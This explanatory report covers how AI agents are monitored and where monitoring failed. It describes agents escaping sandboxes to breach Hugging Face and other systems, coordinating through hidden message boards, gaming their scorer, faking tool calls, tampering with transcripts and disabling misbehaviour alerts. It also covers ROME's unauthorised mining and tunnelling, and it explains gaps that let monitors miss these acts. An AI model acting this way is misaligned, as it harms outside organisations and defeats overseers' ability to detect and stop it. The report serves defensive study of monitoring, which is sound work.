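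The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic thinks this may be because a longer transcript is harder to read and the agent's explanations influence the decision. Leaving out the agent's messages also prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something.

Giving the classifier facts about the environment was more useful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples of misconduct, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

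An agent's written reasoning can also supply context, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### Ranking by possible harm

Reviewers with limited time can start with the alerts that might involve the most harm. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor gave 34 of Astra's turns a severity of 3 or higher, while about 7,400 tasks had a flag with a severity of 1 or 2. A team that read only the flags at 3 or higher would avoid more than 99% of the review work.

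A monitor may give a low score to the early steps of privilege escalation, such as searching for credentials, because they have not yet done any damage. Ranking alerts by what the agent could do next would help, but it would also move more harmless searches up the queue.

When Anthropic analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Reviewers could use these scores to look first at serious actions that nobody had requested. An authorised deletion of old data would then rank below an unauthorised one, but an unauthorised action that the model mistook for an authorised one could end up far down the list.

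Ranking alerts by severity delays the review of minor ones. If a team can review 20 alerts a day and receives 15 severe and 50 minor ones, it has time for only five of the minor alerts, and the backlog grows by 45 a day. The team will never review most of the minor alerts unless the company adds staff or reduces false alarms.

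## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure what the models could do at full strength, OpenAI had removed its production safeguards from the test environment, including the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. No second model reviewed the agents' actions, and OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour was not running on these evaluations either, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, which covers a company post of October 29. We therefore can't use the case to estimate how often agents break into other systems during ordinary work. But OpenAI published a technical report in August that lists events to the minute, so we can compare each alert with what the agents were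 doing and what the staff decided.

### Warnings before the breach

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could fetch packages from outside that network, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

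Agents began misusing Artifactory during training, two months before the breach. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch outside web pages for them. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the disallowed internet access, but training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that another, "highly persistent" model began training on June 11 with access to the same Artifactory. OpenAI attributes most of the later intrusion to an internal research model trained for persistence, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

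On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renews access tokens and became administrators of the service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries the same connection on many machines to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

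Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and the service went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with added code that could run commands on the server. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked exploitation of the flaw and built a new instance without the shared credential. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

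### The breach and the late discovery

Agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours after the service had come online. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time using folder names as messages. On July 10, one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset. Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose secrets, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Within 13 hours they went from a single compromised server process to administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

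Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, a security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles that belonged to Artifactory. The investigation led to an outside storage account where agents had left Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and its investigators had found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory in their evidence.

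| Date | Signal and its source | Delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Staff saw a message board and disallowed internet access | About the same day | Training continued |
| June 27 | Security tool: port sweep | Within 28 hours of the agents becoming administrators | On-call staff let the run continue |
| July 5 | Service monitoring: Artifactory outage | Almost nine days after the agents became administrators | Rebuild the service; resume evaluations on July 7 |
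| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement | Five days after the first breach | Ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Security tool: unusual identity-related calls | Just over eight days after the first breach | Investigate, then stop ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials, matched with Hugging Face's evidence | Nine days after the first breach | Inform Hugging Face; block the evaluation altogether |

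### Failures to detect, interpret and act

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies, because another sensor won't help if staff dismiss what it records.

On June 27, the sensor worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but they let the run continue. Their decision is easier to understand because a port sweep during a hacking evaluation looks like the assigned work, just as troubleshooting looked like an attack in Snowflake's sessions. But each agent's task was to attack one particular program, and these agents were probing a network they shared with everyone else. The responders knew this and could have stopped the run for that reason.

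On July 5, responders misinterpreted the compromise as mainly a flaw in one product, so they fixed the product. They did not establish why agents from separate runs had spent over a week working together inside it, even though they had preserved its storage. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board at the time. However, a team had seen it in May, and the responders of June 27 had described it. The company needed a way to get those two observations to the people handling the outage.

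Detection failed after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert between July 7 and July 19, although agents regained internet access, took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes and broke into another company. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The July 5 investigation had already found an unauthorised administrator, so an alert for each new administrator account would have been an obvious addition to the rebuilt service.

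OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes further, calling the models' increasing probing and communication during training "not that hidden". That criticism seems too harsh about the training data, since OpenAI measured those trends afterwards with a monitor it had adjusted to look for them. It is fair about May 26 and June 27, when people noticed the behaviour without that monitor.

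### How many runs hid one attack

Because many workloads shared a credential, Artifactory would have recorded their notes, outside requests and ordinary package installations under one account. Removing that credential in July did not solve the problem. Activity on the second message board was even harder to attribute, because agents could create its folders without logging in.

Network records had a similar gap. An agent's machine contacted only Artifactory, an approved internal service, which then contacted the outside website. The record of that outside connection therefore listed Artifactory as the source. To find the agent responsible, an analyst would have to match the connection to one of the requests Artifactory received at about the same time, when thousands of agents were using the service.

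The attack was also divided among many runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found the user credentials and worked out how to extract secrets from the server. Another then ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others repeated these methods or used the results. In one run that OpenAI describes, the agent only read four files from a public Hugging Face dataset. The files contained output that other agents had taken from compromised servers, but a monitor that examined this run alone would have recorded a download from a popular website.

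Grouping alerts by run, which saves work in ordinary deployments, would have split this case across hundreds of reviews. Grouping them by the shared service, Artifactory, would have worked better. Each agent averaged about 58 messages over five days, which is hardly conspicuous, but Artifactory received more than 500 an hour in total. A rule against every new folder would probably have fired constantly, since installing packages also adds entries to a cache. A narrower rule could have flagged folders whose names matched no known package, though such a rule is much easier to think of now that people have seen agents communicate through folder names.

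### The outage as a security alarm

A capacity alarm led to the discovery of the first compromise. Agents had gained administrator privileges on Artifactory and kept them for almost nine days without OpenAI's security monitoring detecting it. They then used the service so heavily that it collapsed, and the engineers who came to repair it noticed accounts and settings that did not belong there.

The discovery depended on luck. Agents that sent fewer messages might have kept their access for much longer, and OpenAI's timeline lists no second outage that revealed their return in July. A defender can get a warning earlier by setting an alarm at a request rate well below the level at which the service fails. It would also make sense to check the list of administrators whenever a service fails under unexplained load.

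The agents' token use contained another clue. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. Difficulty mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. For each task, that makes an unsolved one

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved.

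High token use usually means only that an agent is stuck, but in this evaluation being stuck was a common first step towards an intrusion. A token alarm would still have had poor precision, because at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the board. A lower token limit on tasks that no model had solved would have ended many of the relevant runs early, but it might also have stopped a model from solving one of those tasks for the first time.

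### What METR and Redwood found

The main outside account comes from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

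OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to calculate the correct answer to any task. From a published paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents could already have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

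Wijk and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack began quickly joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, but many argued that it would help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

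The incident combined the main causes of abnormal behaviour in agents. The evaluation contained impossible tasks, which are an ordinary fault. The messages between agents worked much like prompt injection, because agents followed instructions from a source with no authority over them. Many agents also overreached before they had read any message. Repairing the tasks would have removed the most common starting point, but agents would still have trusted one another's instructions.

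The most worrying finding for anyone who relies on transcripts is that agents learned to falsify them. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their own. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls, where the transcript showed one command while the agent's machine ran another, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better fakes.

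OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the outside findings, because Wijk and colleagues found the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. A monitor can guard against such fakes by comparing the trajectory with system calls recorded by a sensor that the agent cannot reach. Reading the agents' reasoning would also have helped in this case. Agents wrote openly about the tampering, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning.

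### OpenAI's retrospective tests

OpenAI wrote in August that its newer chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In October it added that when it replayed the recorded activity, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. ANI's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's belief that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services".

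That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline. Agents reached an outside website just after midnight on July 8, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed secrets. A lead of "more than 30 hours" fits better with a later event, on the night of July 9, when an agent with root access to its sandbox's virtual machine got past the network controls. If the 30 minutes are counted from that event, the alert would still have come before the Hugging Face breach, but too late for another intrusion that morning, in which agents ran commands inside a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider.

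The replay gives no false alarm rate, because it covers one known incident. The same monitor would have had to read the reasoning of tens of thousands of agents that had been assigned to hack, and much of that reasoning would sound alarming. OpenAI had improved its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour while investigating the case. If the replay used those improvements, it tested the monitor on an incident that had helped to shape the monitor. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

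The larger assumption is that staff would have acted on the alert. On June 27, on-call staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. A replay can measure when a monitor fires, but it can't test what an engineer would have decided. The claim about detection is still plausible, because the agents described their plans in plain words and an escape to the internet is much less ambiguous than a port sweep.

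OpenAI also tested Auto-review, the model that checks Codex's requests for extra permissions. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every tested run from the incident. The company does not say how many runs it tested, what share of the dangerous actions Auto-review would have flagged, or how many harmless ones.

Whether "most" is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and that its errors are independent. If one flag ends the run, an agent that needs five dangerous actions will complete them all with probability

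0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001,

or one time in 100,000. If a flag blocks only that action, agents can keep trying until an attempt gets through. With about 700 agents sharing whatever worked, one success could have been enough for all of them. Many of the early steps were also requests to a package service that the agents were allowed to use, so the reviewer might never have received them.

OpenAI adds that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that they would have detected the escape, since every ExploitGym task requires hacking. A classifier that flags the assigned work can't distinguish an agent attacking its target from one attacking Hugging Face.

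### From alert to shutdown

OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on frontier models used inside the company and on its most advanced training runs. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that this monitoring did not cover every workload in which a model could use tools. The August plan extends chain-of-thought monitoring to all of these workloads and adds sensors on host machines to detect privilege escalation and unusual workloads. It also adds tripwires, a common minimum set of identity, network and control-plane records, and automatic probes that test whether the controls still work.

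OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to halt all runs of a given evaluation, agent or workload at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

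The pause rule reverses the default that applied in June, when a run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The events of July 19 show its value most clearly. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, and at 15:59 they took full control of a host machine. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented both. Staff would still have stopped the runs in time if they had received the page 30 minutes late and then used their full 30 minutes.

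The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitor flags an event, so the targets don't cover delays before that point, and an event the monitor misses has no deadline. If severe alerts are often false, the rule will also make staff pause harmless work whenever they can't clear an alert within half an hour.

On September 20, during a training run, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is about five times the 30 minutes the pause rule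 allows.

This case is better evidence that the monitor works than the replay is, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. It also shows that the weak point was shutdown rather than detection. The run was still going two hours after an acknowledged escape, which is a containment failure, although Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the fast alert as an opportunity to investigate during the run. OpenAI should test its shutdown as often as its alarms, on harmless, expendable runs.

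OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed 11 days later, on October 1. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

By late October, OpenAI described four layers of review. Lightweight probes examine the model's internal activity. If they detect something concerning, a second model reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent can then reconstruct the whole run. For sensitive workloads, a fourth automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This layer could catch some of the faked tool calls because it does not rely on the transcript alone.

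OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, which lets it estimate missed detections. If the sampling is independent, a kind of misconduct that the probes always miss has a 5% chance of reaching the next layer if it happens once, and about a 51% chance of reaching it at least once if it happens 14 times. The sample is therefore much more likely to reveal a repeated blind spot than a single serious event.

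OpenAI still does not monitor every workload. ANI reports that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only most workloads for other models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. A similar model would probably fall under the weaker commitment, unless OpenAI judged it to be as capable as Astra.

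Agents can also interfere with the monitor itself. On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that flags misbehaviour and turned off its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models more generally tend to avoid monitoring. Two cases can't settle that question, but they are reason enough to deny agents write access to monitoring code and settings.

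### Detection delays in other cases

Hugging Face, the target, cut off access within three days of the first disclosure of secrets, while OpenAI, which owned the agents, took nine days to learn that they were responsible. Other cases took much longer to become public, but the published dates usually show when a company notified someone, not when it first noticed the problem.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to TechSpot, the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The company may have known earlier and been slow to report it, or it may have found the case only while reviewing old runs. In the latter case, the remedy would be a monitor that reads runs as they happen.

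Anthropic's models breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", reports that the company disclosed the breaches on July 30 and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. The earliest case therefore took three to four months to become public. As at OpenAI, the agents were doing hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to contain them, so an alert about hacking alone would not have shown that they had reached real targets. Checking network records from outside the sandbox against a list of permitted targets could have shown this.

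OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). They found developer keys and used them to collect data, all of which turned out to be public. OpenAI disclosed these incidents on September 25. In a separate case, a model turned a page on a public wiki into a message board for agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* criticises OpenAI for keeping this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The wiki's operators had no way of knowing which company's agents were writing there. If OpenAI had told them promptly, they could have removed the page or preserved its edit history.

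## Runaway costs and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining

### ROME's mining during training

ROME is an open-source agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software adjusts it according to its scores. The developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that during this training the agent used the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, running huge numbers of repetitive calculations to earn digital coins. The agent also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside the network but lets an outside computer send traffic back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it.

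The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled mining. The developers suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs with no regular pattern, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

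The match in time between the firewall alerts and the agent's activity is weak evidence by itself. The software that manages ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands of them at once. If 10,000 were running and each spent a tenth of its time executing code, about 1,000 would be doing so at any moment, and almost any firewall alert would coincide with one of them. The model's logs are much stronger evidence because they contain the agent's tool calls, but the developers' account of the incident includes no excerpt from them. It also omits the dates, the number of episodes, the GPU hours, the cost, and how long the agent had been mining before the firewall raised an alert.

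We also don't know why the agent did it. The developers say that no task prompt asked for mining or tunnelling, and they call both "instrumental side effects" of training. An instrumental action serves some further goal, but they don't say which goal mining served. The tunnel is easier to explain, since it might have given the agent access that the sandbox blocked. Alternatively, the agent may have read or installed something malicious, since the developers built many of its tasks from public code repositories. They later planted malicious files and dependencies in training tasks to teach the agent to avoid them, so they knew of this risk, but they don't say whether they had ruled it out as the cause.

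ROME's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, though it is unclear from the account whether those restrictions were active at the time. Limiting access to a short list of permitted hosts would probably have blocked both the tunnel and the mining traffic.

### GPU load on training machines

GPU load would have been a weak signal in this case, because a training server is meant to keep its GPUs busy and hours of full use would look normal.

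Low and rapidly changing loads are normal too. In ROME's training, demand for GPUs peaks just after each update to the model, when many task attempts start at once. Demand then falls until only the slowest attempts are still running. The updates use GPUs in short bursts, and the software moves GPUs between running attempts and updating the model.

In a hypothetical cluster of 100 GPUs, average use is 95% at the peak and 40% in the quiet period. A miner that fully occupies four of the GPUs raises the average by 0.2 percentage points at the peak and 2.4 points in the quiet period. An alarm sensitive enough to detect changes this small would also respond to ordinary variation in how long tasks take.

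A monitor can get more information by checking which process is using each GPU. ROME's training software has a central controller that starts the workers, so a monitor could compare the controller's list of workers with the running processes. A separate mining program would be running but missing from the list. The monitor could also track training progress per GPU-second, which would fall if a miner competed with training for the same GPUs, but not if it used only idle time. Network records could still reveal such a miner, because it normally has to contact other computers to receive work and submit results.

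### The accounting agent's $50,000 loop

Mandiant's September 2026 report describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. According to Help Net Security, the agent made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was reconciling a financial company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. Its formatting tool failed on the record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill, writing for a consultancy, is retelling Mandiant's case, so his account doesn't independently confirm it.

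On these figures, the average call cost

$50,000 / 15,000 ≈ $3.33.

A $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls and prevented 99% of the charges. At an average of 15,000 calls an hour, the agent would have reached the cap 36 seconds into the loop. Each minute's delay in checking the cap would add another $833. A $500 cap might also be too low, since a large month-end reconciliation could legitimately cost more.

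A rule on repeated errors could have stopped the agent even sooner. With a limit of ten failures on the same record, the loop would have cost about $33. The rule would have to match the record and the error rather than the exact command, since an agent trying to repair a value may word each attempt differently.

Neither control fully addresses the disrupted transactions. Churchill writes that the agent could read and write the company's billing databases, and 150 calls may be enough to damage records or block other users. The company could have limited that risk by letting the agent propose corrections in a separate copy of the ledger.

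Costs can also rise without any unusually expensive call. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports an example from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. As an agent's conversation grows, the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the conversation costs about $25, and 20 of them cost about $500.

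The security company Forcepoint simulated a related attack, in which a poisoned source kept giving a research agent more topics to investigate. Without a call budget, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, an automatic cut-off and a limit on how far it could follow related topics, it made one call and spent $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the price and the 500-call limit at which the uncontrolled run ended, so the 500-fold difference doesn't measure how well such controls work. Stopping after one call may also be too strict, since useful research often needs several sources. Forcepoint had not seen this attack outside its simulation.

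### Stolen access to models

A company can also receive a large bill when its own agents are working properly, if someone steals its access to AI models. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant call this theft LLMJacking. The thief usually uses a stolen cloud credential or API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. Mandiant writes that one criminal group stole credentials for AI services in supply chain attacks in March 2026. Coding agents are exposed to such theft because they often install outside packages on machines that hold keys.

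Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who supplied keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to models for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. At about $2 a call and $125,000 an hour, the thief would have reached a $500 cap in about 14 seconds.

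Some reports exaggerate how quickly costs rise. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that they can reach six figures in six minutes, but Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes a passage from Google's report that mentions charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day". Reaching $100,000 in six minutes would take eight times the average rate of the Jet Night case.

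The number of requests alone isn't enough to work out the cost. Business Standard (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a hijacked account in two minutes, before throttling limited the activity. CrowdStrike gives no final bill. The requests varied in size and used several models, and some were only small checks that the service was working, so a flat-rate estimate, such as $400,000 at $2 each, would be unreliable.

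A defender can tell theft from a runaway agent by comparing the number of calls the provider counted with the number the harness logged. If the provider counted 500,000 calls on an agent's key and the harness logged 2,000, somebody else almost certainly made the rest. The comparison could also reveal test requests like those one group sent to check stolen keys, which were too small to trigger the victims' alerts. It works best if each agent has its own key.

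The same difference affects where a cap belongs. A cap in the harness would have stopped the accounting agent, but it wouldn't stop a thief who uses a stolen key to send requests straight to the provider. In that case, the provider has to enforce the limit. Routing all requests through a company gateway helps only if the provider rejects requests from anywhere else, and the gateway itself needs protection. Help Net Security describes one case in which an intruder exploited a flaw in such a gateway to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

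### Signals before the spending starts

In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used stolen access keys to turn on AI services that had been switched off. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's Google Cloud account. The intruder enabled an AI service, created a service account with editing rights, changed the firewall and asked for a larger GPU quota, then ran several large machines at the company's expense.

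Each of those changes is a control-plane event that can occur before much of the spending. A developer starting a new project might make the same changes, so the monitor should check whether the project's owner expected them. For projects that need no AI models, the company can forbid anyone to enable the service and keep the GPU quota at zero. An administrator would then have to approve any exception, which slows some legitimate projects, but the burden is small if such requests are rare.

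Limits on individual accounts are easier to get round. TechRadar quotes Google on an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts to avoid rate limits. Defenders should therefore also track total spending across the billing account. Rapid account creation is itself a warning sign, but a company that gives every agent run a short-lived credential may produce a similar pattern. The company can distinguish its own activity from an intruder's if each credential it issues carries the identifier of a known run.

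In the table, the first visible signal is the earliest event in each account that a suitable log could have recorded, whether or not anyone noticed it. The delay is the time from the start of the activity until it stopped or reached a limit.

| Case and cause | First visible signal | Who saw it | Delay | Cost | Control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME: agent in training | Forbidden network traffic | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the developers | Unknown | Unknown | Permitted hosts for each sandbox |
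| Accounting agent: loop after a tool failure | Repeated failures on one record | Unknown | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Cap checked before each call |
| Jet Night: stolen keys | Calls missing from the company's own logs | Unknown | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | Spending limit at the provider |
| CrowdStrike: hijacked account | Burst of requests | Throttling, then investigators | Two minutes | No final bill | A lower request limit |
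| Google Cloud intrusion: exposed token | Newly enabled AI service | Unknown when it began; Mandiant investigated | Unknown | Unknown | Approval for new services and quotas |

### Late bills and divided responsibility

A cloud provider has to collect usage data from many services, match it to accounts and apply prices and discounts before it can show a cost. Cost alerts therefore arrive after the spending, with a delay that depends on the provider and service. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish business article, says that the provider treats calls made with stolen access as ordinary use and charges the customer for them.

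The amount spent after a budget threshold is roughly

spending rate × (delay in the data + response time).

If the cost data are 15 minutes old and someone needs another ten minutes to revoke the key, the accounting agent would spend about $20,800 after crossing its threshold, and the Jet Night thief about $52,000. Lowering the threshold from $500 to $100 would save only $400 in either case. A company can get an earlier estimate by multiplying its own token counts by the listed prices, and correct it later against the bill. For stolen keys, it needs the provider's live request counts, because its own logs omit the thief's calls.

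Even timely data may go to people who can't interpret them. Finance staff might notice that spending on models has tripled but not know that a new agent is stuck, and security staff might see a new service account but never learn what it costs. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint, who says that security teams "rarely watch cloud billing dashboards" and that finance rarely reviews how agents work. Her company sells security products and she cites no survey, but Mandiant's experience suggests the same. The March edition of Mandiant's report advises security teams to request token data from developers, and describes business units that deploy AI tools without review by IT staff.

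Intruders can exploit the division between security and finance. In one case reported by Help Net Security, an intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills. Security staff could easily assume it belonged to finance. An alert that names the person responsible would let either team ask whether the cost was expected. Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent or revoke the key at night, because these losses can build up in less than an hour.

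### Why these cases give no rate

Published cases are a selected sample. Expensive failures are more likely to become public than cheap ones, because a company whose spending cap stops a loop at $500 has little reason to call Mandiant or tell a journalist. Security companies also choose which investigations to describe, and ROME's developers disclosed their case while explaining why they had added safety data to the model's training.

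Larger collections of incidents don't solve this problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world damage. Its text classifies 19 of these as financial harm, but its chart shows ten. It doesn't give the total number of agent runs for either figure, so neither can be converted into a rate.

Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists that his team saw only a few cases of stolen model access early in 2026 and now sees a whole criminal market. His account is good evidence that the problem has grown, though investigators were probably also looking harder by then. It doesn't show how likely a particular company's keys are to be stolen. For runaway agents, a company can calculate a rate from its own records by dividing the number of runs that a reviewer confirms as runaway by the total number of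 runs.
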